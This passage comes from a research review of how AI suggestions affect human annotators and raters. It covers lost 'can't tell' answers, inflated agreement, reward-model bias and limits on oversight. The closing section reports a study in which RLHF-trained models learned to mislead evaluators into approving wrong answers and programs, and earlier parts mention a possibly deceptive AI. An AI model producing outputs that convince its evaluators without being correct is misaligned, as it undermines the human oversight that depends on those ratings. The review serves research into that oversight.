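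Clinicians with pre-annotations also overlooked terms that the system had not marked, much as the students in the flight task missed events when their aid gave no alert. They found a median of 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for clinicians without pre-annotations. An overlooked term gets neither a label nor an "ambiguous" flag. In the exit survey, everyone with pre-annotations said that the pre-annotations had made the remaining terms easier to label.

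Levy and colleagues did not compare how often clinicians chose "ambiguous match" with and without suggestions. They also excluded from their analysis any term that was ambiguous in the reference labels, just as the mammography researchers dropped category 0. One test by Levy and colleagues suggests that poor suggestions can also produce unwarranted non-answers. When they removed the right concept from the ten recommendations, clinicians said that no concept matched in an average of 6% of cases, although a search would have found one.

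### Typing in the right number

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how much effort it took to disagree with an AI. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures and planted the errors themselves. Each of ten screens showed a table and one figure, which the worker marked "Correct" or "Incorrect". Half the workers also had to type in the right number whenever they chose "Incorrect".

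Workers who had to type missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer figures that were right, so their accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). They seem to have become more reluctant to say "Incorrect" without getting worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. The abstract of the published version of *Bias in the Loop* mentions the missed errors but not the drop in wrongly rejected figures, which makes the typing requirement look more harmful than it was.

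This experiment measured error correction, not abstention, because workers who couldn't tell still had to choose one of the two answers. The effect of a "can't tell" button would have depended on how much work it required. If it required no typing, some workers would probably have pressed it to avoid looking up the right number, and abstention might have risen. If it required a written explanation, "Correct" would have been the only quick way to finish the screen.

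Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms. Only 1,230 of the workers had taken the attitude survey. Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong made no clear difference to how workers treated the rest.

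A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers also made no measurable difference. Money did help people with AI assistance in the film experiments, but they gained or lost 10 cents on every answer. With the £0.75 bonus, nine in ten workers would get nothing extra however carefully they checked.

The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions on the screen. In a table from BlackBerry, 79% of workers rejected an AI figure that was correct for a technical reason, which deference to the AI can't explain. Many of these workers probably thought they had found a mistake, so they might not have used a "can't tell" button if they'd had one.

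### When several labels are plausible

Annotators often label things that have no agreed right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment on this kind of labelling with 410 online workers. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Annotators chose which of 20 themes applied to each excerpt, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" or "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each excerpt without help, and other groups of five labelled it with themes suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4.

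The suggestions appeared as a plain line of text, a line of text that identified them as coming from AI, or highlighted labels in the form itself. The ranges in the table cover all three versions, but the F1 score with suggestions is only for the plain line of text.

| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels also chosen by at least 3 of 5 annotators | 40% | 81–87% |
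| GPT-4's labels also chosen by all 5 | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 score measures how well two sets of labels match, penalising both missing and extra labels, and a perfect match scores 1. By this measure, GPT-4 seems much better at the task when the people who set the standard have seen its answers, even though its labels were the same in both columns.

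The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn about New Yorkers. A majority of annotators found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with text suggestions.

Annotators with suggestions were no faster, though they may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on the built-in comprehension checks. The film participants and the Romanian radiology residents also gained more confidence than accuracy.

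None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. An unassisted annotator can easily overlook one of 20 themes, and the suggestion may have been a useful reminder. But the labels from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama matched each other better than either model's labels matched those of unassisted people. The two models may therefore share a way of applying the themes that people adopt only after seeing it suggested.

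Annotators could leave an excerpt unlabeled, but Schroeder and colleagues don't describe an "unsure" option. A blank could mean "none of these themes applies" or "I can't tell", so counting the blanks would not show how many doubts the suggestions removed.

### Agreement without knowledge

Researchers often judge the quality of labels by how much annotators agree. This makes sense when annotators work independently, because people who reach the same answer separately are probably responding to something in the material. If they have all seen the same AI suggestion, they may agree because of the suggestion.

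Suppose an item has two equally plausible labels, and each annotator working alone picks one at random. Two annotators will agree half the time. Now suppose that everyone sees the same suggestion, follows it 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Each annotator then gives the suggested label with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and two annotators agree with probability:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

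Agreement between annotators rises from 50% to about 75%, although they know no more about the item. If the suggestion is right half the time, each annotator's accuracy remains 50%. The chance that all five members of a panel give the suggested label rises from 3% to 44%, and the chance that a majority give it rises from 50% to 97%.

Disagreement matters especially where annotators can't abstain. If five people who would each have chosen "can't tell" have to guess instead, their split vote is the only sign that the item was ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides evidence that split votes do reflect ambiguity. Its 165 crowd workers disagreed more on texts that had also divided other annotators, both human and language model. Showing every annotator the same AI suggestion can remove this evidence of doubt, even in an interface that never had an "unsure"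 button.

More agreement can also be a real improvement. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) tried to distinguish such improvement from the loss of useful disagreement, using ambiguous surveillance footage. Their 18 volunteers marked when events began and ended, named them, and labeled them normal or abnormal. A suggestion that brings two people into agreement loses nothing of value if they saw the same fight and marked its start a second apart, but it might lose useful information if one saw a fight and the other saw horseplay.

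Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five that already contained the AI's proposed segments and labels, for a total of 180 sessions on 30 videos. With the AI's suggestions, average time fell by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds. Agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Start and end times varied less, while the variety of event labels hardly changed. Gutiérrez and colleagues cautiously conclude that the AI mainly helped people place boundaries and did not greatly narrow the range of interpretations.

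The measure of variety is a weak basis for that conclusion. It is the entropy of the labels:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the video's time, pooled across annotators, that has label c. Suppose all annotators label the first half of a video normal and the second half abnormal. Each label then has a share of 0.5. The shares are the same if half the annotators label the whole video normal and the other half label it all abnormal. The entropy is therefore the same in both cases, although the annotators agree completely in the first and split evenly in the second. So a stable entropy doesn't establish that disagreement survived.

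The record of edits is more reassuring. Annotators relabelled half of the suggested segments and left only 24% unchanged. But they never deleted a segment, which would have left that stretch of video unlabelled.

### Tasks with clear answers

Earlier studies were more favourable to AI suggestions. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reports faster work without noteworthy bias, and greater agreement in one of its two fields, though it compared only three assisted annotators with two unassisted ones. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), suggestions raised both agreement and accuracy. Annotators accepted about 70% of the suggestions throughout, which the researchers took as a sign that the annotators remained critical. The steady rate suggests that their trust was not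 growing, but it does not show whether the suggestions they rejected were incorrect.

Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, asked 54 online workers to sort 79 customer enquiries to a phone company into 21 categories. The correct answers were already known. Some workers had no help, while others saw the five categories ranked most likely by either a weak AI, whose first choice was right 44% of the time, or a stronger one (59%). Accuracy was 72% without help, 79% with the weak AI and 78% with the stronger one. Only the improvement with the weak AI was statistically significant.

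Desmond and colleagues concluded that workers did not over-rely on the AI. This is probably right for the weak AI. The published averages imply that when its first choice was wrong, workers using it still got about 72% of enquiries right, which matches unassisted workers' accuracy on all enquiries. The same figure for the strong AI was only about 60%, and workers accepted its wrong first choices 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the weak AI. But the enquiries the strong AI got wrong may also have been hard for people. Without knowing how unassisted workers did on those enquiries, we can't tell whether the strong AI made workers less accurate on them.

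Annotators can check an AI suggestion more easily when there is a clear right answer. A worker who reads a complaint about dropped calls can see that "Network Complaints" fits and "Swap Device" does not. In a conversation about vaccines, an annotator may find little reason to reject any plausible theme. Greater agreement is also more likely to mean greater accuracy when there is one right answer and most people can recognise it.

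However, the annotator has to be able to check the answer, which isn't possible in every task with a right answer. The emissions tables had right answers, but workers missed more than two thirds of the errors that depended on the definitions. Some workers could honestly have answered "can't tell," even though an expert could tell.

### Suggestions that nobody recorded

Some annotators get AI suggestions without their employer's knowledge. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of workers given a summarising task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models to do it. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at around 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste,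 cut this by about half.

These estimates are old and come from a task that suits chatbots unusually well. More recently, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. This figure doesn't measure the share of workers who used AI, and some researchers may have received AI-written responses without noticing.

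There is less evidence about ratings, but it comes from the work most relevant here. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve rating ChatGPT's replies. Two said that people had lost the work for using AI, and one admitted using it. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it catches. These accounts don't show how common the practice is. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output, so even a rating made without AI may not reflect the rater's judgment.

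Covert AI use is probably harder to detect in ratings than in writing. Researchers look for signs such as a generic style and telltale formatting, which a multiple-choice answer doesn't have. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a method for multiple-choice tasks because most detectors need plenty of text.

When a worker who doesn't know the answer asks a chatbot, they submit a label where they might have abstained, and that label enters the data as independent human judgment. If several workers ask the same chatbot, their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

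Hidden AI use would also make experiments understate AI's effect on abstention. Suppose people abstain on 32% of questions without AI and 2% with it, as in the third film study. If 30% of the group assigned to work without AI secretly used a chatbot and abstained on 2% of questions, the whole group's abstention rate would fall to 23%. The measured effect would shrink from 30 percentage points to 21.

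## What does a missing "can't tell" do to a model trained on the labels?

When raters follow an AI's suggestion instead of saying "can't tell", a reward model can learn to prefer one kind of answer over another that is just as good. The harm depends mainly on how often the suggestions are right and whether their errors all favor the same kind of answer. It also depends on what developers would have done with the abstentions, which they often discard.

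### How preference datasets handle indecision

In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), raters had to choose one of two replies, then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Raters who couldn't tell still had to pick a winner, and the last option grouped them with raters who saw a tiny difference. Meta turned the choices into winners and losers, and used the strength ratings only to set the target gap between the reward model's scores for the two replies.

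The trained reward models matched the rater's choice in 81% to 94% of "significantly better" pairs, but in only about 55% of "unsure" pairs. Guessing would match 50%, so the forced choices on the unsure pairs probably contained little that a model could learn.

More recent datasets still make little use of indecision. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected over 40,000 comparisons on a six-point scale with no tie, plus the option "Neither response is valid". They removed any sample for which even one rater chose that option. For the others, they kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the sample if those still differed by more than two points. They published the remaining samples whose ratings averaged out to a tie, but did not train their reward models on them.

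Raters for another dataset, MultiPref, recorded a tie in about 26% of their annotations. *ResponseRank* (2025) excluded those annotations from both training and testing. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 website comparisons, with every tie removed.

Filtering can remove most of a dataset. For *MER 2026* (2026), three raters compared each pair of descriptions of the emotions in a video, and they could call a tie. The organisers kept only the samples on which the raters reached a consensus, which cut the number from 1,000 to 380. They then removed the one sample that the raters agreed was a tie, which left 379.

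The human audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) did offer something close to "can't tell". Annotators could choose either response, "Tie", or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option doesn't distinguish a rater who can't judge from one who is certain that both answers are bad.

### Adding ties to the formula

The formula for reward models in the first section, called the Bradley-Terry model, has no place for a tie. It takes a more convenient form if each answer i, with score rᵢ, has a "strength" λᵢ = exp(rᵢ):

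P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), Chen, Yang and colleagues use an extension that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, which adds a third outcome:

P(i beats j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ) / (λᵢ + λⱼ + 2ν√(λᵢλⱼ))

The parameter ν (nu), which is zero or greater, controls how common ties are. At ν = 0 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. At ν = 1, two equally strong answers tie half the time. Ties become rarer as the gap in strength between the answers grows.

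Users of Chatbot Arena, who vote between the replies of two AI models, declare ties more often when the models are close in strength. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with plenty of votes, but 21.1% for pairs that were almost evenly matched.

### A preference out of nothing

Suppose two answers are equally good and raters compare them 100 times. Without help, they call 50 ties and give each answer 25 wins. An AI assistant then recommends one of the answers, and 46 of the 50 ties become wins for that answer. These numbers are hypothetical, but the share of abstentions that disappears is similar to the share in the film experiments.

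| Situation | Wins for the AI's favourite | Wins for the other answer | Ties | Fitted gap in score, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion, ties allowed | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| No suggestion, undecided raters must guess | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggestion, 46 ties become wins | 71 | 25 | 4 | 1.04 |

The gap in the last row is ln(71/25), or about 1.04, which corresponds to a 74% win rate. This difference does not exist; the raters who had a view of their own are still split 25 to 25. Even if only 10 of the 50 ties become wins, the fitted gap is 0.34 and the predicted win rate is 58%.

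A formula that allows for ties can't solve this, because nobody recorded the ties. Davidson's model gives the same gap of 1.04 if ν is fitted to these counts. If ν is fixed at 1, the value Chen and colleagues chose, the fitted gap is about 1.99, which implies that the favourite wins 88% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. The gap is larger because, with ν at 1, equal answers should tie half the time, so the lack of ties counts as evidence that the answers differ.

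Forcing undecided raters to guess at random weakens real preferences in the trained model, whereas a shared suggestion can create a false one. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), Liu, Ge and Zhu used another tie model, by Rao and Kupper, to prove that the fitted gap is too small if raters pick at random whenever they would have called a tie. If equal answers tie half the time in that model, a true gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.77, while a true gap of zero stays at zero.

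Preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. The example of 100 comparisons of the same two answers is therefore better understood as 100 different pairs that share a feature, such as a long reply against an equally good short one. If the assistant usually recommends the long reply, the reward model learns to reward length. If its recommendations follow no pattern, the errors mostly cancel out and the main effect is noise.

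### Why more raters don't repair this

Developers often collect several ratings per item and take a majority vote. This works well when raters make their mistakes independently. If each of five raters is wrong 30% of the time, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.16

If 25 raters are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is below 2%. But if all the raters copy the same suggestions, and those suggestions are wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, however many raters there are.

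Partial copying is nearly as bad as full copying. Suppose the suggestion is wrong 30% of the time, and each rater follows it 70% of the time and otherwise makes an independent judgment that is also wrong 30% of the time. The majority of five raters is then wrong about 28% of the time. Adding more raters raises this towards 30%, because the majority of a larger group matches the suggestion more often.

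Quality filters can make this worse. The rules for HelpSteer3-Preference often exclude a close pair from training when raters disagree about it. If the raters all see the same suggestion and follow it, the pair passes the filter with high agreement. Wang and colleagues prohibited their raters from using language models, which prevents this as long as the raters obey.

### When the assistant resembles the model in training

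An assistant might lean the same way every time because it favours answers like its own. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. This could create a feedback loop if a developer uses its current model to advise raters:

1. The assistant recommends replies in its own style.
2. Raters who can't tell which reply is better follow the recommendation.
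3. The reward model learns to give that style higher scores.
4. Training makes the next model use the style more.
5. The developer uses the new model as the next assistant.

The loop could get stronger as training goes on. When a model settles into one style, the two replies in a pair become more alike and raters find them harder to tell apart, so the assistant would decide more of the labels. But developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which should slow the drift.

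Developers already repeat some of these steps. Meta collected new comparisons for *Llama 2* in weekly batches, using the latest versions of the model, because a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on unfamiliar outputs. No AI advised those raters, so each batch added new human judgment. The same schedule would add less new human judgment if an assistant from the same model family advised the raters.

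Developers also have a practical reason to keep the models closely related. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could work significantly worse when the reward model and the trained model came from different families. They studied reward models, not assistants that advise people, but a developer might well build both from the same model.

These findings support separate steps of the loop but do not establish that the whole loop occurs. A direct test would run for several rounds, with raters receiving advice from the trained model's own family, from an unrelated model, or from no AI. Experts without AI help would then compare the final models. If the loop is real, the first group's model should move furthest towards the assistant's style without the experts liking it any better.

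### What models learn from recorded doubt

Reward models can be too decisive even when raters record their ties honestly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of replies. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On MultiPref pairs with a clear winner, a leading reward model gave its preferred reply an average 84% chance of winning, compared with 76% on pairs that most raters had called a tie.

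Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. On MultiPref, this made the models better at detecting pairs that divided raters, improving their result from 0.46 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their accuracy at predicting the preferred reply stayed at about 66%. Most of the disagreements involved things like length or an unclear prompt, so this is better evidence about differences in taste than about raters who didn't know which reply was better.

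Reward models do better when several answers are plainly correct. Malik and colleagues tested them on requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should rate every right answer above every wrong one, without large differences among the right ones. On this test, the leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100.

Training on ties helps in some studies, though the gains are uneven:

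- In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues used 182,000 human-labelled comparisons of AI-generated videos. A standard reward model gave many tied pairs sizeable gaps. A version that modelled ties raised accuracy on motion quality from 59.4% to 64.6% when the test included ties, but accuracy on overall quality only went from 61.2% to 61.5%.
- In *SoliReward* (2025), Lian, Zhong and colleagues added ties between pairs of videos that had each passed a quality check. The reward model's accuracy barely changed (77.6% to 78.3%), but a video generator trained with it improved from 0.869 to 0.900 on a test of how realistic its people looked.
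- Chen and colleagues worked with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding near-ties to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse. Versions that modelled ties performed about as well as DPO trained on clear preferences alone, while changing the original model less.
- Khorasani and colleagues estimated how noisy the comparisons for each prompt were and adjusted the training to match. Together with strength ratings and a correction for length, this beat DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two test sets, with a reward model as the judge. They made several changes at once, so the gain may not come from the noise estimates.

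Lian and colleagues' result suggests that a reward model's accuracy may not reveal the harm from losing ties. They argue that without ties, nothing stops a reward model from giving a few good videos exceptionally high scores, and the generator then learns to copy whatever earned those scores. They did not treat two failed videos as tied, because one may be much worse than the other. For the same reason, a "both bad" answer should not automatically count as a tie.

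Not every study finds a benefit. *RENEW* (2026) compared leaving ties out with counting them as half a preference for each side, and found small differences in no consistent direction. But its ties came from an exact computer measurement in simple puzzle environments, so they involved no human doubt.

Most of these studies also lacked ties recorded by people. Chen and colleagues chose near-ties using automatic scores, and Lian and colleagues assumed that two videos were equal if both had passed. Liu, Ge and Zhu tested training with ties but used language models to label the ties because suitable human data was scarce.

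### When losing an abstention is a gain

Dropping the items that raters abstain on also distorts the data. Suppose raters abstain on 10% of 500 easy pairs and 60% of 500 hard ones. If the developers drop those pairs, hard pairs fall from half the data to 31%. Raters are probably most often unsure when a mistake is subtle, so the reward model would learn mainly from obvious mistakes.

Dropping ties also exaggerates small differences. If one answer wins 30 comparisons, the other wins 20 and 50 end in a tie, the first answer's win rate is 60% without the ties but 55% if each tie counts as half a win.

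A good assistant could therefore improve the data by helping raters label items that they would have skipped. The new labels help if their chance of being right, p, exceeds the answering threshold from the first section, where g is the gain from a right label, l the loss from a wrong one and a the value of the lost abstention:

p > (a + l) / (g + l)

If developers drop abstentions, a is roughly zero. If they train on ties or send the item to an expert, a is higher and the assistant has to be more accurate.

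For preference data, p is lower than the assistant's accuracy suggests, because when two answers are equally good, labeling either one as better is a mistake. So p = s × q, where s is the share of skipped pairs that have a better answer, and q is how often the new label picks that answer.

Suppose q is 80%, an abstention has no effect, and a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good. New labels then help overall only if p is above 50%. If 80% of the skipped pairs have a better answer, p is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the new labels help. If only 60% do, p is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, and they do slight harm.

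Equal values for g and l are reasonable when errors are scattered, because a wrong label then roughly cancels out a right one. When the errors all favour the same style, equal values understate the harm of a wrong label. If a wrong label does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 75%. An assistant with the same 80% accuracy would then help only if at least 94% of the skipped pairs had a better answer.

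The break-even condition also covers only the items that raters would have skipped. Suggestions can also turn right labels into wrong ones, each a loss of g + l. In the third film study, these changes accounted for more than a third of the extra wrong answers. An assistant that meets the condition on skipped items could therefore still make the dataset worse.

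## What happens when AI helps people rate AI outputs?

When AI helps people rate AI outputs, they usually do better on items the AI gets right but can do worse on items it gets wrong. The most promising exception is help that shows evidence without a verdict. A Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues compared several kinds of help, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often raters answered "can't assess" in any condition, so we don't know whether the help changed how often people abstained.

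### How much of the AI's work to show

The study's 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed.

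The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. Letting people decide the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with those 280 sentences, though it had done worse on them than people had. They assigned about 72 raters to each of ten conditions. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a short debate. The table shows individual accuracy in five of the conditions.

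| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

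(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives the accuracy without help as 69.3% in a chart caption, but 67.3% fits the breakdown better. The gain from evidence is therefore about 6 points, not 4.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments became much better at confirming its correct verdicts but much worse at catching its mistakes. They over-relied on the AI despite repeated warnings that it could mislead them. Raters in every assisted group also took longer per sentence than those without help.

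*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways to prevent over-reliance. One gets people to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other helps them understand the system through explanations or statements of its certainty. The DeepMind results favour the first. Adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent over-reliance, although the scores were fairly accurate.

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations are the best form of help. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and judgments, their accuracy on its mistakes fell (p < 0.001). Quotations improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), but this gain would not be significant after a strict correction for comparing nine kinds of help with the same baseline. Quotations did significantly better than the debate format and judgments shown with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other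 kinds of help.

The best kind of help also depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with no help, reasoning and judgments added 14.7 points when the AI was right and cost about 16.5 when it was wrong. If s is the share of sentences the AI gets right, the net effect is:

14.7s − 16.5(1 − s)

On the 280 sentences, s was 0.605 and the net gain was about 2.4 points. If s were below about 0.53, this kind of help would produce a net loss. If its effects stayed the same on easier sentences, it would beat evidence alone once the AI was right about 74% of the time. But the AI may do better on its own on those sentences, so an organisation might not need a human verdict.

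### Practice and pay

The researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. This vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, up from 71.3% without help. It raised the combined system's accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 89.3% to 91.3%.

Some of this gain probably came from practice. The unassisted ratings were from the first round of the study, while people from any earlier round could take part in the repeat. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with unassisted raters from the same pool and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. Evidence no longer gave individual raters a significant advantage on the hard sentences.

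By then, fuller help was lowering accuracy. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1% for raters without help and 70.0% for raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence. A skilled rater has more correct judgments to lose by following the AI. An organisation that tests an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it after it starts to lower their accuracy.

A bonus for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences the AI had got wrong, unassisted raters were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus, compared with 61.4% without it. Raters who were offered the same bonus but saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still did much worse on those sentences than the unassisted raters. Paying for each answer had helped in the film experiments, but an 80% target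 may have seemed too high to fact-checkers who were normally right about 70% of the time.

### Why voting helped less

AI help had smaller benefits in a broader follow-up led by Rishub Jain, the DeepMind study's first author. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined nine datasets that included science questions, long stories and conversations with a possibly deceptive AI. They recruited over 420 people and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the AI. On the main test set, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. Letting people decide some items raised accuracy to only 69.3%, and the study was far too small to reliably detect a gain of that size.

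On 122 test items where the AI was unsure, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their individual accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% without help. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second increase could easily be due to chance. People did no worse on the AI's mistakes with help than without it, but the help didn't clearly improve their ability to catch those mistakes. Xu and colleagues make the stronger claim that people over-relied on the AI.

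The majority votes are better evidence of a problem. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% when people worked without help, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% when they could see the AI's two answers. We would expect this if people who saw the same suggestions made the same mistakes. On 20 questions that required searching for facts, the majority vote got nine right without help and six with it. The AI also got six right.

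In the DeepMind repeat with evidence but no AI verdict, voting still added more than 9 points on the hard sentences. In the later round, voting raised the combined system's best result by 0.8 points with evidence and by 0.2 points with the fullest help. The two studies used different tasks, and the differences in the second comparison are small. Still, the results suggest that withholding the AI's verdict may also keep raters independent enough for voting to correct individual errors.

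Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into smaller ones, asking people about the parts where the AI was unsure, and having the AI assemble a final answer. This method helped with some factual questions but scored zero on all 17 deception items in the low-confidence test. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI might create subtasks about gardening and never ask whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously. Raters then had no chance to judge the deception or to say that they couldn't tell.

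Researchers behind this work have left DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit where they plan to continue it. It has an initial grant of $11 million, of which $4 million is still only pledged. Its first goal is to build better judges, which may be people, AI systems or combinations of the two.

### Checking an answer you have already seen

Searching for evidence may help less once people know the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose questions so that the AI's direct answer was right three times in four, and told participants it was usually but not always right.

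In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by adopting the AI's direct answer every time. They moved towards that answer more when it was right. The average shift would take someone who began 50% confident in the AI's answer to 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

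Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the discussion. They deferred less and were more accurate when the AI's direct answer was wrong, although that comparison was unplanned. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the arguments showed no significant benefit in the planned test.

In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the AI's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together information from several questions, or both. In another 20, the AI argued for the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions may work less well with newer models that contradict themselves less often.

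The second study gave people more time and better sources. It asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without them. In the first group of recruits, people with the lists did slightly but significantly worse than people without them. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

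Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the second group of recruits, who earned an extra $15 for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what we already believe. Someone who finds support for one claim in the AI's explanation may become more confident in the AI's conclusion, even if the mistake is elsewhere.

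Misleading sources could also make people confident in wrong answers. A question that fooled GPT-4 may lead even a careful person to unhelpful web pages. To separate this effect from the AI's influence, researchers could check whether people who do similar research without seeing the AI's answer become just as confident in the same wrong answers.

Ten other people did the research without help from AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among those who saw the answers, clustering around the AI's score of 75%. The unassisted group was small and not randomly assigned, but the pattern suggests that the AI's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

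Earlier results were more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who could question an AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the AI were less likely to be right. They suggest that some people succeeded by answering the questions they knew and copying the AI on the rest. Copying the AI is a sensible alternative to saying "I don't know", but people can do it without being able to spot the AI's mistakes. The strategy will also help less as AI systems learn the facts that people now contribute.

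### Outputs that became more convincing

In these experiments, the AI had not been trained to win over the people checking it. Training on human ratings can have that effect without anyone intending it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes to check each program. The training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more of the outputs that were wrong:

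| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
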